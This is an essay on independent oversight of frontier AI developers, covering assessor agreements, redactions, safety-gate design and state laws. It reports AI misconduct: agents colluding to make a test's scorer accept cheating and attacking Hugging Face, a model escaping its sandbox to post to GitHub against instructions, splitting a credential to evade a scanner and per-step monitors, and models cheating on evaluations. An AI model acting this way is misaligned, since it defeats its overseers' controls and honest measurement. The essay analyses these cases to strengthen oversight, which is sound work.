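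The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board already has regular contact with safety staff. Employees who think a manager is playing down a result can also use an anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. This arrangement suits an employee who has seen someone break a rule better than it suits a tester who agrees that everyone followed the rules but thinks the model is more dangerous than the summary suggests.

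OpenAI's policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. An employee still has to decide whether a worrying result is serious enough to justify bypassing their manager.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. For a week after the attack ended, nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected it with the company's own test. Letting safety staff report directly to the board would have made no difference during that week, because they had nothing to report.

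OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the team started a week before OpenAI revealed details of the attack in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The public therefore got a detailed account 44 days after the attack ended.

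People had believed that one or two agents were responsible for the attack until METR's outside investigation found that roughly 700 had taken part, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

The investigators also explained what the agents were trying to do. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) described a joint effort, lasting several days, to make the hacking test's scoring system accept cheating. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that effort. Because hundreds of agents cooperated for days, OpenAI has to do more than build a better sandbox, the obvious remedy for a single escape. It also has to ask what its training had taught the agents and why nobody was reading their messages.

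The messages recorded the misbehaviour in detail, but nobody at the company read them. An automatic log of findings would have the same problem if nobody had the time or tools to go through it.

The outsiders also had little time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported working at OpenAI for six days in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. If all three had only read messages for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

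OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, a period more than twice as long. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Lack of time therefore seems to have limited the investigation more than censorship did. In six days, three people found that the attack involved hundreds of agents, which suggests that a longer investigation might have found more.

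METR now wants developers to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. California alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI alone. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and there is no complete public count to compare them with.

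### System cards and assessors' reports

A developer chooses which tests to describe in a system card and how to describe them. It can still be candid, as OpenAI was about Astra's ability to evade monitoring. But readers can't tell which results the developer left out, and no one is assigned to challenge its interpretation in the card.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside reviewer with access to internal data can add. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might speed up AI research dangerously, and it gave METR a private version and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating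 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's work was accelerating.

An assessor can also explain that a number is unreliable. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but a company could have published any one of them in a system card without writing anything false.

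OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement. METR wrote that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information, and that OpenAI's comments hadn't led it to change any conclusion. But OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

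The note makes the post more believable, since METR had little to gain from pointing out its own weak position. It also shows how much depended on OpenAI's restraint. If the company had blocked an alarming conclusion, readers might never have known about it.

Government testers can have similar trouble. OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified serious attempt to get forbidden help with hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to check this properly. The safeguards may have worked as OpenAI claimed, but the public had only the company's statement to rely on.

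METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving and had shared the incidents. But it warned that a later model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. More testing before release wouldn't solve this problem. METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether the model's behaviour had really improved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development, and that assessors should have the same access as employees.

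### The November agreements

Sam Altman seemed to accept this argument. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, he said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

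On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The agreements differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Length or extent | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring records and approved employees |
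| METR | One very large training run; a second assessment awaits agreement | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, and training, testing and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Work during training runs | What is happening inside models as they train | Internal models and systems |

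METR may set its own priorities within the training run, but the run is a small part of what it asked to see. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions that Apollo will try to answer: whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke them into doing so, whether they do it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

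Apollo will publish two reports, but under the terms thezvi quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but presumably couldn't tell them what the engineer had said.

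According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI provides computing power and desks but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who will work there and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI turned down. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if such removals meaningfully affected its conclusions.

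Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but it can't publish results about any such model. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model, so under these terms Transluce could have tested that model, found it alarming and been unable to tell the public.

It could have told the board, though. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it. This partly solves an old problem, since the directors will hear about OpenAI's tests from people who don't work for its chief executive, but the directors will still decide whether to act on what they hear.

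Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its work to make models safer, although it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may do a great deal for safety, but its role is closer to helping OpenAI's developers than to checking their work.

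### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees matters because they "tell you what you're missing".

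If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in knowing who receives its confidential information. But an employee who wants to tell an assessor that their manager is hiding a problem probably won't do it if Apollo has to tell the company first.

Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI in a separate dispute, objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company can choose the people, the questions and much of the evidence. thezvi was more positive, calling the assessors credible and their projects valuable, but he concluded that OpenAI hadn't met Altman's pledge. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check is the auditor's job under layered oversight, so OpenAI has brought in expert testers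 but hasn't had the audit done.

OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and to have the company confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

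The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they don't satisfy Altman's pledge. "Employee-like" access never had to be unlimited, since even an ordinary employee presumably can't open every file at OpenAI, but it should at least have meant being able to ask a colleague a question without checking a list. Still, Apollo will have four months inside the company, while outside testers have often had only days with a model, and assessors can now tell the public what they didn't get to see. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. The pilot will look like a reasonable first step if that assessment goes ahead on good terms, but OpenAI's critics will have been right if it offers the same terms again.

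### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviews with its researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI's help with the research explained much of the speedup. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although the companies it works with give it access to models.

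METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, but the public got much less. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

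Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially damaging and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

He also wrote that METR's work had begun well before Anthropic's September pledge and was separate from it. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic can work closely with outsiders, but it doesn't count as keeping the pledge. A fair comparison with OpenAI's November agreements would require knowing the terms Anthropic gives the evaluators it brings in under the pledge.

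METR had far more time at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it could show the public much less of its evidence. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is more secretive than OpenAI. The attack was already public when METR arrived at OpenAI, whereas the pace of Anthropic's research was one of its most valuable secrets shortly before it sold shares to the public.

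### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this. A later Wall Street Journal article linked the dismissals to chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's complaint was about information they had shared while working with outsiders on safety. If so, both sides could be telling the truth. The three may have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to help an assessor OpenAI had invited, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule sincerely without realising how this would look to everyone else who deals with assessors.

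Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the rule. A researcher who casually sent an outsider details of an unreleased model would deserve less sympathy than one who answered a question that the investigation had raised. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the messages, but it could give the three researchers the written explanation they say they never got and let the board's Safety and Security Committee review the case.

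Regardless of who was right, an employee who talks to Apollo next month will know that OpenAI fired three people over sharing information with outsiders. The employee may say less as protection, unless the company spells out what can be shared. The approved lists in the November agreements could help, because an employee on the list at least knows that the conversation is allowed.

After OpenAI announced the agreements, the three researchers argued publicly that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide, and that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that outside assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in their access during his last week. He had asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have an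 obvious grievance against OpenAI, but their description of the access matches what Transluce and Apollo published.

### Promises not to criticise a former employer

People who leave a company can often speak more freely than those who stay, unless they have signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a clause can cover even true statements. Google DeepMind has used a lifelong clause, though it has since partly withdrawn it.

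A lifetime non-disparagement clause is hard to justify as a way of protecting secrets, because a confidentiality agreement already stops a former employee from publishing a model's design. The clause also discourages them from saying that the safety tests were rushed, even when saying so would reveal nothing a competitor could use. A partial withdrawal helps, but people unsure what the rest of the clause covers may stay quiet to be safe. Google DeepMind could remove those doubts by telling everyone who signed the clause, in plain language, that they may criticise its safety work.

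Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements that limited what some former employees could say. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes one that required the departing employee to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", so people bound by it couldn't easily explain their silence. The post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so, and recorded their answers in a spreadsheet. As more of them answered, it became easier to guess who was still bound.

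The spreadsheet cleverly addressed a problem that a company shouldn't create, but it could only show who might be silent, not what they knew. Whistleblower laws may protect some reports to the authorities even if a contract forbids them, but they don't give the public an engineer's frank opinion of a safety team.

### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Some findings shouldn't be made public. Suppose testers discover that a model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. Publishing the questions that worked and the model's answers would help an attacker. The public needs to know that the model poses this danger, roughly how the testers established it, and whether the safeguards now stop the model from giving that help. A second biologist can check the questions and answers under secure conditions.

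Security flaws usually need to stay secret only temporarily. If an assessor finds a way out of a sandbox, the company should have time to close it before anyone publishes the details, which is a sensible reason for OpenAI's principle of fixing problems first. But the secrecy needs an end date, or a company could delay an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished.

Redactions of trade secrets are harder to judge, because the company's interests and the public's can overlap. McCandlish may be right that a detailed account of Anthropic's methods would help other developers speed up. Redacting the details also protects Anthropic's lead over those developers. An outsider can't tell which reason mattered more, and the people at Anthropic who made the decision may not be entirely sure either.

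It helps to have separate rules for publishing conclusions and publishing evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore knew that METR was worried and that they couldn't check all of its reasons, which is frustrating but honest. Under the terms of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion. An assessor should refuse that condition if it can, because a confidential conclusion doesn't warn the public.

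Someone who can evaluate the redacted evidence and has no stake in the launch should still see it. Transluce's arrangement sends the full report to the board's committee, but the directors may not have the technical knowledge to tell whether a redacted graph supports the conclusion, so they would need their own adviser. A government institute would be more independent of the company and could do the same job if it had the right experts and enough time and access to check the evidence.

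The company usually decides what to redact, and an assessor who disagrees can only complain in public. OpenAI's promise not to withhold evidence from Apollo just because it is unfavourable is a good rule, but OpenAI decides how to apply it. An independent referee bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the disputed passage and decide whether publishing it would help an attacker or a competitor. Most disputes would probably be about a few paragraphs, and the referee could settle them in days.

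## What keeps a safety gate working

A company can weaken a safety gate without removing it. It can redefine the danger threshold as a model approaches it, or give testers less time, as OpenAI reportedly did between GPT-4 and o3. It can also grant exceptions one at a time, each of which may seem reasonable. NASA did this with the space shuttle until about three-quarters of the most critical components were flying on waivers. Or the company can leave the rule unchanged while dangerous work happens somewhere the rule doesn't cover.

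A standalone safety team and a team of builders are equally vulnerable to company leaders changing the rules that either team applies.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

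Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The danger thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

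Williams and Freund, of the think tank GovAI, add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They consider three options Anthropic had. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they think was the best option, although they disliked the change at first.

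Their first option seems less hopeless after the summer of 2026. OpenAI's training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, and it still released one of the world's strongest models in September. A company could promise short pauses like these, but it would be harder to promise a pause that had to last until someone invented new security technology.

The pledge had also done some good. Anthropic says that making safeguards a requirement for launch pushed staff to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. So the gate worked while its conditions were affordable to meet, and Anthropic rewrote it before they became very expensive.

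People inside and outside Anthropic had thought the pledge was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. If he is right, employees were relying on a promise that their leaders could withdraw.

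Version 3.0 also replaced a capability threshold, a change that attracted less attention. The old threshold covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this threshold, but acknowledged that it was getting harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, which was roughly the old policy's next level up.

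This looks bad, though Anthropic had volunteered a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. It also now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some of the same material. A fixed threshold is a weak gate if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. But a company that replaces one should ideally do so when no model is near it, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the science or the launch schedule prompted the change.

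Anthropic revised its framework seven times between October 2024 and May 2026, loosening it in some ways and tightening it in others. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. A revision in April 2026, by contrast, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Counting revisions is therefore less useful than asking whether each one made the next release easier, and who outside the launch had to agree to it.

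Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a public list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards almost three months early. This work is useful, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, set the deadline and judged the result.

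On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January. He called this a proactive step and said that no incident had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause shows that a company can slow down without having promised to, but the pledge would have mattered if Anthropic's leaders had preferred to go ahead.

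### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a less protected model, on the reasoning that holding back one model does little good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

The conditions attached to the clause, such as staying more protective than the competitor, are sensible, and a company that applied them honestly might never do much harm with it. But the clause lets the least careful developer of capable models lower the standard for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could go down to 70% and still be the more protective of the two. Attackers would already have the rival's model, but weakening OpenAI's safeguards would give them a second model to try, and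 a method that failed on one might work on the other.

A clause in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy works in the other direction, committing the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. It would help if developers adopted both clauses or neither, since a company with only OpenAI's version may weaken its safeguards in response to rivals without any matching commitment to strengthen them.

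OpenAI's leaders now want a rule that would apply to all developers. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed threshold. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. It also relies heavily on a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Anthropic sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the company's own thresholds, and developers could easily have the same trouble with a shared one.

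### Models that never reach the release gate

Many of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use, so a gate just before public release would not have prevented them.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's long-running model, which misbehaved while employees were using it. In one exercise, employees told the model, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, to post its results only to the company's internal chat. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on required results to be submitted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

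On another task, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never checked the whole credential. The model openly described what it was doing. A monitor that judged one action at a time could have approved every step.

OpenAI said it paused access because its tests, written for models that worked for shorter periods, hadn't captured this behaviour. After improving the model and its monitoring, staff replayed situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Others might well rate one of the misses as more serious, since the model had tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' computing environments.

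OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in a research-stage test where OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. OpenAI had just strengthened its controls on internal use when it learned of this serious failure at the stage before. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that developers' published evaluations may not represent how they actually use their models.

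A company that wants to know the most a model can do has to test it without the filters that would make it refuse, so turning safeguards off for a test isn't careless in itself. But the sandbox is then nearly the only protection left, and someone should have to approve the test with that in mind.

The companies' written rules still focus on release. OpenAI applies its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In practice, OpenAI has gone further than its compliance document. By November it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools, and it had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access.

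A standalone team could check such models only if a rule gave it authority from the first training run. OpenAI's September proposal could provide that authority.

### Making a gate harder to skip

Anthropic called its old policy an "internal forcing function". A forcing function is a rule or consequence that makes skipping a safety gate difficult, makes it visible, or penalizes it. Some forcing functions need few resources and could be in place within weeks.

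The simplest way to keep a safety gate working is to make "no" the default, so that a model doesn't advance until someone approves the next step. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply this to frontier reinforcement learning runs. If nobody wrote the required safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, the run would stop.

OpenAI's guidelines set out what the document should cover. As The Indian Express describes them, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which work must stop. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, since training against it could teach the model to hide its intentions. Staff should use saved versions of the model to attack the sandbox and look for gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and have an alarm that automatically pauses a run and alerts someone.

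The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure this would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI implemented all of it. OpenAI conceded that AI safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It has since introduced safety cases, but outsiders can't easily judge how demanding they are.

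A default of "no" also puts a lot of pressure on whoever has to say yes. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips and each costs $2 an hour. Leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, and a reviewer who holds up the run to ask for a missing section will soon hear about it. The builders have to write most of the safety case because they know what they did, but the reviewer needs to be someone who won't be blamed for the idle chips. The company could also plan other work for the chips during reviews, which would greatly reduce the cost of saying no.

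People who write safety cases start with the conclusion that the run should continue and then look for evidence, a weakness that the default can't fix. A company could pay a second person to write the best case against continuing and require the decision-maker to read both.

A minimum testing time protects the quality of tests by removing the reward for hurrying. Anthropic's experience in 2024 shows that requiring tests at frequent intervals can make them worse, since the easiest way to meet a deadline is to test less. Anthropic has now adopted a minimum for one purpose only, and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. The proposal by annawang would start at 10 days and cover nearly all internal uses. Two weeks would be enough to investigate a tester's bad feeling about a model, but GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities.

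Companies also need to record each exception, including who allowed it, what the objection was, and when the permission expires. The expiry date matters most because a permanent exception becomes normal practice. If a team may run one test without a monitor until 1 March, somebody has to ask again on that date. Directors could also use the record to see whether exceptions are becoming more common, for example if there were four in spring and 19 in autumn.

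Anthropic has parts of such a system. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead with a model partly because it judges that the model adds little to the risk competitors already create. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. In 2024 the company also published a list of its own lapses, which is a good habit to form before a serious lapse occurs. The list included some tests that had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do. Anthropic judged that all of the lapses posed minimal risk.

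### Testing the reviewers

None of this shows whether the reviewers would recognise a dangerous model. Their record of past decisions usually can't show it either.

Suppose a company has put 20 models through its release gate and has never held one back. A critic will call the gate a formality, and the company will reply that its models were safe. Imagine that the gate holds each release with the same probability, *p*, and that the releases are independent. The chance of seeing no holds in 20 releases is then

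(1 − *p*)²⁰

The chance of seeing no holds in 20 releases falls to 5% when the hold rate, *p*, is about 0.14. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between zero and about 14%. The gate might never stop anything, or it might stop about one release in seven and have stopped none of these 20 by chance. Even an exact hold rate wouldn't settle the argument, because nobody knows how many of the 20 models should have been held.

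The company can learn more by planting faults in review files. Someone outside the launch prepares ten files that look ordinary but each contain a serious problem. In one, a monitor was off for six hours of a test. In another, the model under review is a version that researchers secretly trained to cheat when it detects no monitoring. The reviewers know that such files exist but not which ones. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

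If the reviewers catch six of the ten faults, the best estimate is that they detect 60% of faults like these. With only ten faults, the 95% interval is wide, from about 26% to 88%, but it already rules out a gate that catches almost nothing or almost everything. Catching 60 out of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 70%.

Suppose two of the company's 20 models had a real problem as hard to spot as the planted ones.

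| True detection rate | Chance that both models got through | Chance that at least one got through |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 55% | 93% |
| 60% | 16% | 64% |
| 88% | 1% | 23% |

If two models were bad, a gate that catches 60% of faults would still have about a one-in-six chance of releasing both and recording no holds.

A test with planted faults also needs clean files, because reviewers who object to everything would score 100%, and the company should count false alarms. The person who wants the launch mustn't choose the faults. A high score shows only that reviewers can catch the kinds of fault that someone thought of planting. OpenAI's long-running model got past tests written by people who hadn't imagined what it would do, and they probably wouldn't have planted that behaviour either. Real incidents are the best source of new faults, so OpenAI's replays of past misbehaviour were a good idea.

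Planted faults could also help with the dispute about where safety staff should sit. A company could send the same files to a separate safety team and to reviewers embedded with the builders, then compare what each group catches and how long it takes. That would be more direct evidence than anything from NASA or the banks. No frontier developer seems to have published such a comparison.

### Why a company's own rules may not last

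All these measures depend on the consent of the people they restrain. A chief executive can stop planting faults if they prove embarrassing, move a standalone team, or give an embedded team new targets. A company is most likely to weaken a rule when following it would require a sacrifice, which is also when the rule is needed.

Competition makes this worse even for leaders with good intentions. Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. If that is right, no single company can maintain an expensive gate for long, however it arranges its safety staff. Only someone outside the companies can apply the same rule to all of them. Williams and Freund similarly write that, by its own logic, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. Writing in Transformer about the release of GPT-5.5, Shakeel Hashim argued that no frontier developer should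 decide whether its own model is safe to release, because developers have no duty to listen to the government experts who test their models.

The usual reply is that the law is slow. Tests that are state of the art when a legislature starts writing a bill may be useless by the time it passes, and companies that must comply with them will treat compliance as paperwork. Paperwork didn't protect Equifax, which had risk registers when hackers got in through a known flaw. Regulators would also face the same scientific problem as Anthropic. If a company with full access to its model can't tell whether the model has crossed a biological threshold, an inspector may not be able to either.

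A government can also misuse the power to stop a model. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants much stronger rules. But he accepts that some officials in the Trump administration have been so hostile to Anthropic that they might use such a power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. US export restrictions, though made for another purpose, have already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

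These are good objections to a law that prescribes particular tests, but weaker ones to a law that makes companies publish their own rules, follow them, submit to audits and explain any change. Legislators don't need to update the second kind of law as the science changes, because the companies supply the technical content. American states have chosen roughly this approach.

### The laws so far

| Rule | Main duties for frontier developers | Start date | Maximum penalty |
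|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
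| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models; assess and reduce severe risks; secure the models; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Opponents of the federal proposals usually defend it together with the laws of California and New York.

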